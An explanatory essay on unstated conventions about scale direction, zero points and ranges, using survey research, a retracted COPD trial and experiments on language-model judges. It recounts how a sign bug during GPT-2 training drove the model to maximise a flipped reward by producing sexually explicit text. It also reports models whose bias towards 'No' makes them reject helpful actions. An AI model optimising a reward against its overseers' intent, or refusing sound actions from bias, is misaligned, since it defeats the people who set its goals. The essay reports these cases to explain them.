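# Unstated conventions about scales and boundaries, and the misreadings they cause

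## What is an unstated convention, and what makes a misreading silent?

An unstated convention is a shared practice that a request relies on but does not mention. Requests that involve numbers, dates and ranges depend on many such conventions, such as which end of a scale is good or which day begins a week. When the writer and the reader of a request follow different conventions, the reader may carry out a different task from the one the writer intended, and both may be sure the request was clear. The reader may be a colleague, a computer program or a language model.

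A manager might ask an assistant, "Score last week's incident reports from 0 to 10 for safety and send me those between 3 and 6." "Last week" can mean the latest full week from Monday to Sunday, the latest full week from Sunday to Saturday, or the seven days up to the moment of asking. A score of 10 can mean the safest report or the most dangerous one. The range can include both 3 and 6, neither, only 3, or only 6. These choices are independent, so the request has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 readings, where a reading is an interpretation with every open choice settled. The count would be higher if it also covered whether the scores must be whole numbers and whether "safety" refers to the incident itself or to the way staff handled it.

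### How a reversed scale can pass unseen

In this request, the direction of the scale is surprisingly easy to get wrong without noticing, even though a reversal would rate the best reports as the worst.

Suppose the manager takes 10 to mean safest and the assistant takes it to mean most dangerous, but they otherwise judge every report the same way and both score in whole numbers. A report that the manager would score s then gets 10 − s from the assistant. The assistant sends every report with a score from 3 to 6, inclusive, which the manager would score from 4 to 7.

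| Manager's score (10 = safest) | Assistant's score (10 = most dangerous) | Does the manager want it? | Does the assistant send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | yes | no |
| 4 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 7 | 3 | no | yes |

Reports that the manager would score 4, 5 or 6 arrive under either reading of the scale. If the assistant attaches its scores, they all fall between 3 and 6, as the manager asked. The 5s match, while the manager's 4s are marked 6 and the 6s are marked 4, a two-point gap that the manager could easily put down to a difference in judgement. The manager's 7s arrive marked 3, and they look safer than that score suggests if the manager reads them closely. The manager's 3s, the most dangerous reports the manager wanted to see, never arrive.

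Reversing the scale turns a band from a to b into one from 10 − b to 10 − a, a shift of 10 − (a + b) points. The shift is one point for 3 to 6 and zero for 4 to 6, where the reversal doesn't change which reports the manager gets. For 0 to 3 it is seven points, so a manager who asked for the most dangerous reports would receive the safest and would probably notice the mistake on the first page. If the assistant excludes 3 and includes 6, both directions of the scale select the reports at 4, 5 and 6, so the 24 readings produce at most 21 different selections.

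### What makes a practice a convention

Each of the 24 readings follows a practice that works well among people who share it, so none is a blunder. The philosopher David Lewis gave a fairly exact account of such practices in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view.

Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which several people must each choose an action, the result depends on what all of them choose, and more than one combination would suit everybody. Drivers on a narrow road care little whether they keep left or right, as long as the others do the same. If a telephone call breaks off, one person should call back and the other should wait, but it hardly matters who does which. Choosing which day starts the week is the same kind of problem. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the writer's payoff and the second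 is the reader's.

| | Reader counts from Monday | Reader counts from Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer counts from Monday** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Writer counts from Sunday** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two cells with a payoff of 1 are equilibria because neither person would gain by switching alone. The table gives no reason to choose Monday over Sunday.

A convention is a regularity in behaviour that settles such a problem for a group that faces it repeatedly. Lewis's full definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, has five clauses. Everyone conforms to the regularity. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform. And there is some other regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone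 would prefer on the same proviso. This last clause requires a workable alternative, and it separates driving on the right from eating and sleeping, which are just as regular but are not conventions. Lewis adds that all of this must be common knowledge in the group: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. (His final version allows occasional exceptions.)

The direction of a scale fits the signalling game, a variant that Lewis also discusses. One player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other sees only the signal and must act on it. With two states and two signals, there are two equally good ways to pair them, and the players succeed if they use the same pairing. A score of 10 is a signal that can mean "safest" or "most dangerous", and either meaning works if the people using the scale have settled on the same one.

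Lewis's definition ties every convention to a particular population, so a request can be misread when it passes from one population to another. Suppose one office counts weeks from Monday and another counts from Sunday. Within each office, all five clauses of the definition hold, and everyone's expectations about their colleagues are correct. When a request passes between the offices, the writer and the reader both keep those expectations. Neither is being careless, since each has years of good evidence, but that evidence is about their own colleagues and not about each other.

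Critics have attacked nearly every part of the definition, and one objection bears directly on requests. If all five clauses are common knowledge, people must know that an alternative exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that an isolated society might believe, as a matter of religion, that its language is the only possible one, and the language would still be conventional. Burge seems right, and the point also applies to calendars and scales. Someone who has only ever seen weeks that begin on Monday follows a convention without knowing it, and so is very unlikely to think of mentioning it.

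A convention may not need a group. *Convention for One* describes Kate, who sometimes takes a pill during the night and tips the bottle over to remind herself in the morning that she has taken it. She could just as well have used the upright bottle to mean this. Likewise, a manager who has rated incidents in a private notebook for years, with 10 as the worst, has a convention that a new assistant has had no chance to learn.

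### Why a working convention goes unmentioned

Lewis wrote of "conventions that we did not create by agreeing and that we cannot describe". People rarely state a convention in a request if they have never put it into words. Even when they could state it, doing so takes time and doesn't help a reader who already shares it.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) measured this in a time-critical task where alerts pointed people to problems. Some alerts named the exact problem, and others left the listener to work it out. After the less specific alerts, the listener's first click was right 92.7% of the time (793 of 855). These alerts lasted 1,697 milliseconds on average, compared with 2,845 for fully specified ones. Listeners needed about 620 milliseconds more to think after a less specific alert, but this was less than the 1,148 milliseconds saved by the shorter alert.

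Asking people to spell out what they mean can also provoke hostility. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1967) told students to start an ordinary conversation with a friend or acquaintance and insist that the other person clarify commonplace remarks. Twenty-three students reported 25 such encounters. One asked a member of her car pool what she meant by saying that she had had a flat tire, and the woman replied with hostility, "A flat tire is a flat tire." Another student was asked how his girlfriend was feeling. When he asked whether this meant physically or mentally, his friend wanted to know what was the matter with him. Garfinkel prints only typical excerpts, so we cannot tell from them how often people react like this. The excerpts do suggest that people expect others to supply the background of a remark, which Garfinkel called "seen but unnoticed", and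 take a request to state it as a sign that something is wrong with the person asking.

Machines also rely on unstated conventions. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) studied how commercial data services respond to queries written by language models. One service had a language setting whose documentation listed no accepted values, and full language names returned no results. This did no harm, because every model supplied the two-letter codes "en", "es" and "fr" from a widely known international standard. The paper concludes that an undisclosed convention is dangerous only when it is also unguessable. That holds for this case, but the scale in the manager's request can be misread even though its direction is very easy to guess, because two people can make different guesses with equal ease.

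### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Philosophers of language use the word "ambiguous" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it often describes any unclear request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity from two related concepts.

An ambiguous expression has several definite meanings, and the listener has to pick one. "Bat", for example, can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A vague expression can have a single meaning and still lack a sharp boundary. The usual example is "tall". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* points out that there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. An underspecified expression leaves out information. If someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says they will visit "one of my sisters", every word is clear, but the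 listener still does not know which city is meant.

The borders between these are less clear than in the examples. In the analysis of *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), "harmful" is ambiguous between physical, emotional and reputational harm, among others, and it still has borderline cases once a reader has settled on emotional harm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity. The Stanford entry argues against this because both meanings of "bat" definitely belong to the word, while the many possible cut-offs for "tall" are only acceptable ways to make the word more precise.

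Researchers who study AI systems distinguish ambiguity from underspecification for practical purposes, but not all in the same way. *LHAW* (2026) defines an ambiguous request as one with several valid interpretations that each lead to a complete answer, and an underspecified request as one that lacks information without which nobody can solve the task. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. They call a request ambiguous if it leaves open which problem the user is posing, and underspecified if the problem is clear but facts needed to solve it are missing. The manager's request does not fit neatly into either set of definitions, because it lacks information but the assistant can still finish the job 24 times without it.

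*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the account that fits best. It treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of a request together with its context. A request is underspecified when its wording and the available context do not settle which of several readings the writer intends. The same sentence from the manager may therefore be well specified for a colleague who has scored these reports for ten years and underspecified for a newcomer.

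Huang and colleagues argue that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas underspecification leaves no such trace, and a model can silently assume the missing values and answer confidently. They offer this as an argument, not a measurement. The claim about ambiguity seems too strong for human readers, who often pass over ambiguous words without noticing a second meaning. The claim about underspecification fits the scale well, because "From 0 to 10 for safety" contains no odd word that might make a reader stop.

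### The conditions for a silent misreading

An underspecified request does not always lead to error, because the reader may happen to choose the reading that the writer intended. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between the meaning a speaker meant to communicate, M, and the meaning a listener reconstructed, M̂. The distance between them must reach a threshold, d(M, M̂) ≥ τ, at which the listener acts, commits or concludes differently as a result. By this definition, a misunderstanding can occur without anyone noticing.

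The threshold helps with the unusual case in which a manager would select the reports scored 4, 5 and 6 whichever way the scale runs. Reversing the scale does no harm if the manager only reads the reports, but if the manager copies the scores into a chart, the chart will be upside down.

A silent misreading is a reading that differs from the writer's and produces no error or doubt on either side. Both readings must be coherent, because if the assistant's interpretation made nonsense of part of the request, the assistant would stop and ask. Technical specifications can also allow more than one coherent reading. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes specifications for how communication equipment exchanges messages in which each statement may be correct, but the text does not determine how to handle some message that it permits. Two manufacturers can then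 build components that handle that message in incompatible ways.

Both readings must also give plausible results. Li and colleagues report two contrasting cases from one people-search service, which they reached through a platform run by an organisation they are affiliated with. A correctly written query for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people. When the query used "vice_president" instead of the service's own term, "vp", it found none, which might make a careful user suspicious. When it used the right term but wrote the range as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the range without an error message and returned 160,884 people, so the query appeared to have worked even though most of those people were at companies of the wrong size. Abbaschian makes the more general point that a large divergence may produce visible inconsistencies, while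 a small but consequential one can leave an exchange looking ordinary. A band of 3 to 6 that has shifted by one point is a small divergence of this kind.

Finally, a misreading stays silent only if nothing prompts a comparison that would reveal it. *Must AI Spell It Out?* could count the 62 wrong first clicks because the researchers knew which problems each alert referred to. Li and colleagues could tell that the service had discarded the range because they reran the query without one and again got 160,884 people. The manager has no answer key and no second list, and would need to have the same reports scored again with the scale reversed, which few people do without a reason. With communication equipment, the comparison may come late or never, because the gap in the specification may go unnoticed as long as one manufacturer supplies every component.

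## Which end of a scale is the good end?

Scale direction is the choice of which end of a scale stands for more, better or safer. A safety score and a risk score can both run from 0 to 10 and still have opposite directions. On a safety score, 0 normally means that something is as dangerous as it can be. On a risk score, 0 means that there is no risk. A report that scores 8 for safety would score about 2 for risk. (Zero can also be the neutral middle of a scale, as on one from −5 to 5.)

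People usually work out a scale's direction from its name. A higher number means more of the thing named, so a 10 for safety is safe and a 10 for risk is risky. But people also tend to expect higher numbers to be better, as with test marks. These two habits lead to the same reading of a safety score but conflict on a risk score, because more risk is worse.

A manager who asks for scores "from 0 to 10 for safety" may mean that 10 is the safest, but "safety" can also name the subject of the rating, as it does in "safety incident". An assistant who normally grades incidents by severity may take the request to mean "rate the safety problem" and give the worst report a 10. Someone who sees only a 2 in a spreadsheet column headed "Safety" has even less information about which end of the scale is good.

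A school grade is hard to interpret from the number alone. German schools grade from 1 (very good) to 6 (unsatisfactory), while most Swiss schools use the same six numbers with 6 as the best. A 2 is therefore a good grade in Germany but a clear fail in most Swiss schools. However, 4 is the lowest passing grade in both countries, so someone who reads a Swiss 4 as a German one still understands it correctly and has no reason to suspect that they will misread the next grade.

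### Reversed items in surveys

Survey designers reverse the direction of some items on purpose. Many questionnaires consist of Likert items, which are statements that people rate on a scale such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A questionnaire on self-esteem might include "I am satisfied with myself" and also a reversed item, "I feel useless". Before adding up the answers, the researcher replaces an answer s to the reversed item with 6 − s, so that a high number means high self-esteem on both.

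Someone with very high self-esteem should answer 5 to the first statement and 1 to the second, which is reverse-scored, so both answers score 5. If the person answers 5 to both, the second answer scores 1 and the average falls to 3, which wrongly indicates middling self-esteem.

*Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed Likert items* (Swain, Weathers and Niedrich, 2008) used four experiments and an exploratory study of published data to measure how often people misrespond, meaning that they choose answers on the same side of the neutral point for both reversed and ordinary items. Misresponse to reversed items averaged about 20%, twice the level that earlier simulation studies had identified as a problem.

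Swain and colleagues concluded that reversed items are harder to answer. A person has to compare the statement with their own belief, and each extra mental step in that comparison takes time and adds a chance of error. The pattern of errors and response times did not fit either of the more obvious explanations, that careless people read a few items and assume the rest are worded in the same direction, or that agreeable people say yes to most things. *Misresponse to survey questions* (2018) reports two further studies, one using eye-movement recordings, and also concludes that difficulty may matter more than inattention.

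How many people make the mistake depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how they count. In *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024), the IEA, an association that runs international studies of school education, collected results from samples of children, adolescents and adults in different countries. The share of respondents who answered opposite items too similarly ranged from 1% to 36%.

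All these people had the meaning of the answer scale in front of them, and only the direction of the statement changed. The figures suggest that people who are paying attention can lose track of a direction even when it is in full view. They don't measure how often people guess wrong when nobody states a direction.

### The COPD trial with its groups swapped

Researchers can also reverse a code after collecting the data. A team at Johns Hopkins University tested a three-month programme for people in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which makes breathing difficult. The programme supported patients through the move home and helped them manage the disease in the longer term, while a comparison group received usual care. The medical journal JAMA published the trial online on 12 November 2018, according to AJMC's *Intense Support for Hospitalized Patients With COPD Results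 in Fewer Readmissions*. The programme appeared to cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for COPD by about half.

It had done the opposite. Aboumatar and Wise (2019) explain in *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* that the original data labelled the two groups 1 and 2. While preparing the data for analysis, the team recoded these as 0 and 1 the wrong way round. They do not give the original numbering, but such a mistake is easy to make. Suppose 1 stood for the programme and 2 for usual care. Subtracting 1 from each would give the programme's patients a 0, and an analyst who expects 1 to mean "received the programme" would then credit every result to the wrong group.

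The data analyst did run some tests, but their output showed only a variable called "arm", without labels for the groups.

| Result at six months | Published in 2018 | Corrected in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions and emergency visits per patient, programme | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| Admissions and emergency visits per patient, usual care | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Difference in quality-of-life score | −6.69 (P = .04) | 5.18 (P = .11) |

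The quality-of-life score in the last row comes from a questionnaire on which 100 is the worst possible result, so the negative difference in the first version counted as a benefit. Swapping the groups back would have changed −6.69 to 6.69, but the corrected figure is different because the team also fixed a second mistake. Some patients had died after the six-month study period, and the team had replaced their missing scores with 100 when it should have left them missing.

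JAMA retracted the paper and published a corrected version on 8 October 2019, almost eleven months after the trial first appeared. Aboumatar and Wise do not explain what led them to the error. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for practising doctors, had covered the trial as a success in November 2018 and later had to report that the programme did harm.

Johns Hopkins now requires its statisticians to compare the group assignments in an analysis with a separate list from the trial team, at the beginning and end of each computer program. In *When randomisation goes horribly wrong*, Yelland, Lange and colleagues (2025) suggest another safeguard, which is to report a measurement that ought to differ clearly between the groups. In a trial of iron supplements, for example, patients who took iron should have more of it stored in their bodies, and a table showing the reverse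 would expose swapped labels before publication. No blood test can show who received a support programme, but a count of each patient's contacts with the programme's staff might have served the same purpose.

### Political attitudes coded backwards

A reversed code lasted about five years in a series of papers that used data on twins to study why certain personality traits and political attitudes go together. One of the traits was psychoticism, the psychologist Hans Eysenck's term for a mixture that includes tough-mindedness and risk-taking. Despite the name, a high score is not a diagnosis of psychosis.

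Two independent teams collected the data in the United States and Australia during the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers combined the results in the 2000s. For each new project, they extracted the variables they needed and worked from a codebook, a list of what the numbers stand for. The codebook for this project listed higher attitude scores as more conservative, but in the data higher scores meant more liberal views.

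As a result, the 2012 paper in the series reported that people with higher psychoticism were more conservative, and that people higher in neuroticism or social desirability (the tendency to claim admirable qualities that one doesn't have) were more liberal. Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi (2016) acknowledged in *Erratum to "Correlation not Causation"* that all three statements were the wrong way round. Retraction Watch, a website that follows corrections in science, quotes the notice at length.

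Steven Ludeke noticed the problem as a student at the University of Minnesota, while writing about socially desirable answers and political attitudes for a qualifying exam. Ludeke had read many other papers on the subject and told Retraction Watch that this made the error "immediately obvious." Ludeke and Stig Rasmussen described the error in a manuscript, and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* alerted the original researchers. They went back to the first copies of the data and found the faulty codebook.

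The first paper appeared in 2010, and its journal accepted a correction in July 2015. That month, *Correction* (Hatemi and Verhulst, 2015) also amended a later paper. One of its two replacement sentences gives the direction of the scale: "higher values reflect more liberal attitude positions". The erratum to the 2012 paper followed in January 2016.

The reversed result had looked reasonable. One question used to measure psychoticism was "Would you like other people to be afraid of you?", which sounds authoritarian, and researchers usually associate authoritarianism with conservatism. Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin recall in their *Corrigendum to "The nature of the relationship between personality traits and political attitudes"* (2016) that neither they nor the reviewers of any of the papers saw a conflict with earlier work.

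They also argue that the error leaves their main conclusion intact, and the mathematics supports them. Let P be a person's psychoticism score and T their attitude score. Reversing the attitude scale replaces T with c − T, where c is a constant, and this changes only the sign of the covariance, a measure of how two scores vary together:

cov(P, c − T) = −cov(P, T)

The twin analysis divides the covariance into a genetic part g, a part s from the environment twins share, and a part u from experiences they don't share. Reversing the scale changes the sign of all three, so the genetic share, g / (g + s + u), stays the same. The papers' central claim, that most of the covariance between psychoticism and attitudes was genetic, therefore doesn't depend on which attitudes go with which trait.

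Hatemi put it more bluntly to Retraction Watch, saying that none of the papers "give a damn about whether it's plus or minus". That is fair as a defence of the genetic analysis, but the papers did also report which political group scored higher, and here they were plainly wrong. Ludeke pointed out that these were among the largest correlations between personality and politics that anyone had reported, in papers with unusually many citations for the field. (The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had no part in the work, found the causal analysis in the 2012 paper unconvincing whichever way the scale ran.)

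### The sign error in training GPT-2

In 2019 a reversed scale produced a spectacular failure at OpenAI. The company's researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they did this. They showed people four possible continuations of a passage and asked them to pick the best. From these choices they trained a reward model, a second network that gives higher scores to text that people are more likely to prefer. They then trained GPT-2 to maximise

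R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation and r is the score from the reward model. The fraction compares the probability of the continuation under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. The second term penalizes text that drifts too far from what the original model would write, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, GPT-2 could get high scores with strings of gibberish.

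While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. At first sight that should have made matters worse, because changing both signs in the formula would reward the model for drifting away from natural language. Presumably the bug reversed R as a whole and then the penalty once more, so that the penalty ended up working normally. The behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues describe fits an objective of this form:

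−r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

GPT-2 was now learning to write the worst continuation it could while still producing natural English. The human raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if its tone was positive. So the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it started from.

The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after the training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the work, suggests that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line, could have prevented the problem by letting any rater halt the training.

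This was caused by a programming bug, not a misunderstood instruction. The raters had been told which end of the scale was good, and the reward model had learned from their choices, but the bug sent GPT-2 towards the other end. A good reward model makes this kind of bug more damaging because it can also identify the worst text accurately. Unlike the swapped groups in the COPD trial, the error was obvious to anyone who read a few lines of the output.

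### How language models handle a reversed scale

Several experiments have tested language models on reversed scales or questions. In each experiment below, the wording makes clear what every answer means, so the results can show how well a model handles a stated direction, but not which direction it would assume if a request didn't specify one.

The cleanest reversal comes from a test of false balance, the habit of treating two sides of a question as equal when the evidence favours one. On the original scale, 1 meant weighing the evidence properly and 5 meant insisting on equal treatment. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, swapped the two ends so that 5 was the good score, generated new test items to match and questioned the models again. GPT-5's average went from 1.25 to 4.65, close to the 4.75 that an exact reversal would give. The average for OpenAI's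 models went from 1.32 to 4.51 and for Meta's from 1.67 to 4.12, so OpenAI still did best and Meta still did worst.

These averages are all 0.1 to 0.2 points short of a perfect reflection, a gap that the change of test items could easily explain. A more serious limitation is that the models never saw the numbers. They filled a gap in a short text by choosing one of five phrases in shuffled order, and Bosnjakovic then converted the choices into scores. The close match therefore shows that the scoring still worked when the scale was reversed, but it is little evidence of whether a model can keep track of what a 1 or a 5 means.

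Models did worse when the numbers were visible. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave three older models a 21-question depression questionnaire, with four answers per question numbered from 0 to 3. Normally, higher numbers mean a higher risk of depression. The researchers also tested a version with the answers in the opposite order, renumbered so that higher numbers meant a lower risk, and converted the results back to the usual scale for comparison. If the models had gone only by the wording of the answers, their scores should have been about the same on both versions. Instead, GPT-4o mini and a Llama model appeared significantly less depressed on the reversed version, enough to change their severity category. A Qwen model's score rose slightly.

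One explanation for the two drops is that people are drawn towards the highest number, which would raise the depression score on the usual version and lower it on the reversed one. Being drawn towards the last answer in the list would have the same effect. The experiment changed the order and the numbers together, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The order in which a scale's scores are listed can affect the ratings by itself. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested five LLM judges, which are language models used to score texts or other models' answers. They kept 5 as the best score but listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5. This changed between 20% and 46% of the scores, depending on the judge and the set of texts. The changes were mostly small. On the largest set, GPT-4o changed its scores for 23.6% of the texts,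 by about 1.2 points on average. A judge that mistook 1 for the best score would have changed its 5s to 1s, so the models were probably shifting between neighbouring scores rather than reading the scale backwards.

A yes-or-no question also has a direction, and some models handle it badly. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) described situations to models, such as a very dry room, and asked whether using a tool, such as a humidifier, was wise. They scored the evidence in each case from −3 to 3 by how much closer the tool would bring things to normal, and Yes was the right answer for any score above zero. For each model they estimated a crossing point, the evidence score at which it was equally likely to answer Yes or No. A model with a high crossing point needs strong evidence before it recommends the tool.

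They also put the question in reverse to 16 models, with wordings such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that No now meant using the tool. This separates two reasons for a high crossing point. A model that is cautious about acting will be cautious under both wordings. A model that just prefers the word "No" will seem cautious when No means leaving the tool alone and bold when No means using it. If t is the model's real threshold for acting and b is its preference for "No", the crossing points are:

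- t + b when the question is whether the tool is a wise choice
- t − b when the question is whether it is a mistake

Half the sum of the two crossing points gives t, and half the difference gives b. For 12 of the 16 models, t remained above zero, so they were cautious about acting even after this correction. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, t was within one point of zero and b was between 3 and 4, at least as large as the strongest evidence in the test.

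A model with t = 0 and b = 3.5 has a crossing point of 3.5 under the first wording, so more often than not it would answer that even the most helpful tool is not a wise choice. Under the reversed wording its crossing point is −3.5, and it would usually answer that even the most harmful tool is not a mistake.

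## What does zero stand for, and where is it placed?

In the tool experiment, an evidence score of 0 meant the tool would make things neither better nor worse. On the manager's safety scale, 0 is the lowest score a report can get. A scale's zero point is what the value 0 stands for. Two people can agree on which end of a scale is good and still disagree about its zero point.

Zero has three common meanings. It can mean none of the quantity, as when an office has 0 incidents in a week. It can be a neutral midpoint between opposites, as on a scale from −5 (much worse) to 5 (much better), where 0 means no change. It can also be an agreed reference level, such as the freezing point of water for Celsius temperatures or sea level for mountain heights.

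A safety score of 0 works more like a reference level than an absence, because someone has to decide what the worst case is. If a manager sets 0 at last year's worst accident and an assistant sets it at an explosion that destroys the building, the manager will give the same report a lower score, even though both agree that 10 is safest.

### Why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C

The zero point determines whether it makes sense to call one value twice another. The table shows the same two temperatures in three units.

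| Unit | Cooler day | Warmer day | Warmer ÷ cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 1.36 |
| Kelvin | 283.15 | 293.15 | 1.04 |

Only the ratio in kelvins is physically meaningful, because 0 kelvin is the lowest possible temperature. The air pressure in a sealed, rigid container is about 4% higher on the warmer day, not double.

Changing the unit multiplies a value x by some number a, and moving the zero point adds another number b. The ratio of two values then becomes

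(ax₂ + b) / (ax₁ + b)

and for two different values this equals x₂ / x₁ only if b is 0. Differences are safer, because b cancels out when we subtract one value from another. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 15°C in all three units.

Ratios between ratings also depend on where the scale puts zero. Suppose one report scores 6 for safety and another scores 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The second score is a third higher. If the scale is renumbered to run from −5 to 5, the scores become 1 and 3, and the second is now three times the first. Neither comparison measures how much safer the second report is, so the claim that "safety rose by 33%" would mean very little.

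### One question on two ladders

Renumbering a scale can also change the answers people give. In a 1988 survey described in *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Each person chose one of eleven steps on a ladder, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to 5 for the others.

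On the ladder from 0 to 10, 34% of respondents chose the middle step or a lower one, compared with 13% on the ladder from −5 to 5. When both ladders were converted to 0 to 10, the average answer was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

Schwarz and colleagues think that the numbers changed how people interpreted the bottom label. Someone who has had no great successes or failures belongs near the bottom of the scale if "not at all successful" means an absence of success, but in the middle if it means failure, as people may infer from the −5.

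People might also dislike giving themselves a negative score. To check this, the researchers gave 101 students an anonymous questionnaire, and half of them rated their parents instead of themselves. The shift was about as large for parents (from 7.04 to 8.13 for success in life) as for the students themselves (from 5.96 to 7.38). But many people would also be reluctant to call their parents failures, which weakens this evidence.

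A third experiment is more convincing because it tested readers, who had no reason to protect their own pride. Twenty-two students saw how a stranger had rated his satisfaction with his health. Some read that he had chosen 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and others that he had chosen the equivalent step, −4, on a scale from −5 to 5. The first group guessed that he had seen a doctor 1.0 times in the past month, and the second group guessed 2.2 times. A second stranger's rating of his exam results produced a similar gap. The sample was tiny, but the experiment shows fairly directly that readers can draw different conclusions from the same position on a scale.

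A later study found a shift in the opposite direction. Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, analysed interviews with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain about the effects of climate change. The scale was numbered either from 0 to 10 or from −5 to 5, but both versions ran from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", so both clearly had two opposite ends. The negative numbers made the answers more negative. When asked about the effect on people around the world, 82% chose a step below the middle on the scale from −5 to 5, compared with 71% on the scale from 0 to 10.

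Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that the effect depends on the topic, and that people may have used negative numbers to stress how serious climate change is. They could not test this because they had no questions on other topics.

In both studies, fewer people chose the middle step when it was numbered 0 instead of 5 (9% instead of 20% in the German survey), and answers moved towards the side most people already favoured. Perhaps people read 5 as a moderate answer and 0 as no answer at all. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to combine results from the two kinds of scale by adding 5 to the scores from the scale centred on 0.

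### A harmless sentence scored as neutral

Language models can have a similar problem with a zero in the middle. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges. Combining each model with three prompt lengths and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) gave 120 judge designs. Each design rated 501 sentences for sentiment (how negative or positive they were) and 521 for toxicity. For comparison, 10 people had rated each sentiment sentence and 15 had rated each toxicity sentence, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

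Judges using the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, after all scores were converted to the 1 to 7 scale. On the other three scales, the average size of the bias was between 0.10 and 0.13 points. For sentiment, the average bias was 0.08 points on both the −3 to 3 and 1 to 7 scales.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the likely reason is that judges read 0 as "neutral". This causes no problem for sentiment, which has a neutral middle between negative and positive. Toxicity has no opposite, so a completely harmless sentence belongs at −3. If a judge gives it a 0 because nothing is wrong with it, the conversion turns the 0 into a 4, which the human raters' instructions described as "moderately toxic". Making this mistake on one sentence in ten would produce a bias of about 0.3 points. We can't tell from the averages whether the judges did this or made smaller errors on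 many more sentences.

The published averages imply that the bias on the −3 to 3 scale fell from about 0.4 points with the shortest prompt to about 0.15 with the longest. The longest prompt described what each score meant, but it also added examples and a step-by-step procedure, so the descriptions may not explain the whole drop.

The effect is also small compared with the range of the scale. Across both tasks, the judge designs differed from the mean human rating by 0.11 points on average, and 7% were off by more than 0.3. Two widely used toxicity detectors did much worse, rating toxicity 0.82 and 1.03 points too low. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that most of the judges were reliable. A bias of 0.31 could still matter to someone comparing toxicity scores from two studies that used different scales.

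### When the top score is 7.2

A scale doesn't have to include zero at all. To compare scores from different ranges, researchers usually convert them so that the lowest possible score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100:

converted score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This assumes that a judge uses the whole range the same way wherever the range starts and ends. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested the assumption in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (2026) by changing only the range. Their main judge, GPT-5-mini, marked the same 2,284 answers on each scale. They prompted it for a score between the lowest and highest values without specifying which was better, though it evidently treated higher as better.

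On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the top score to 78.9% of the answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5% of them. A 7.0 looks close to the top, but it converts to

100 × (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 80

so an answer that had earned 100 on the first scale could easily get 80 on the second. If a company accepted only answers that scored at least 90, it would reject this one because of the range it had chosen.

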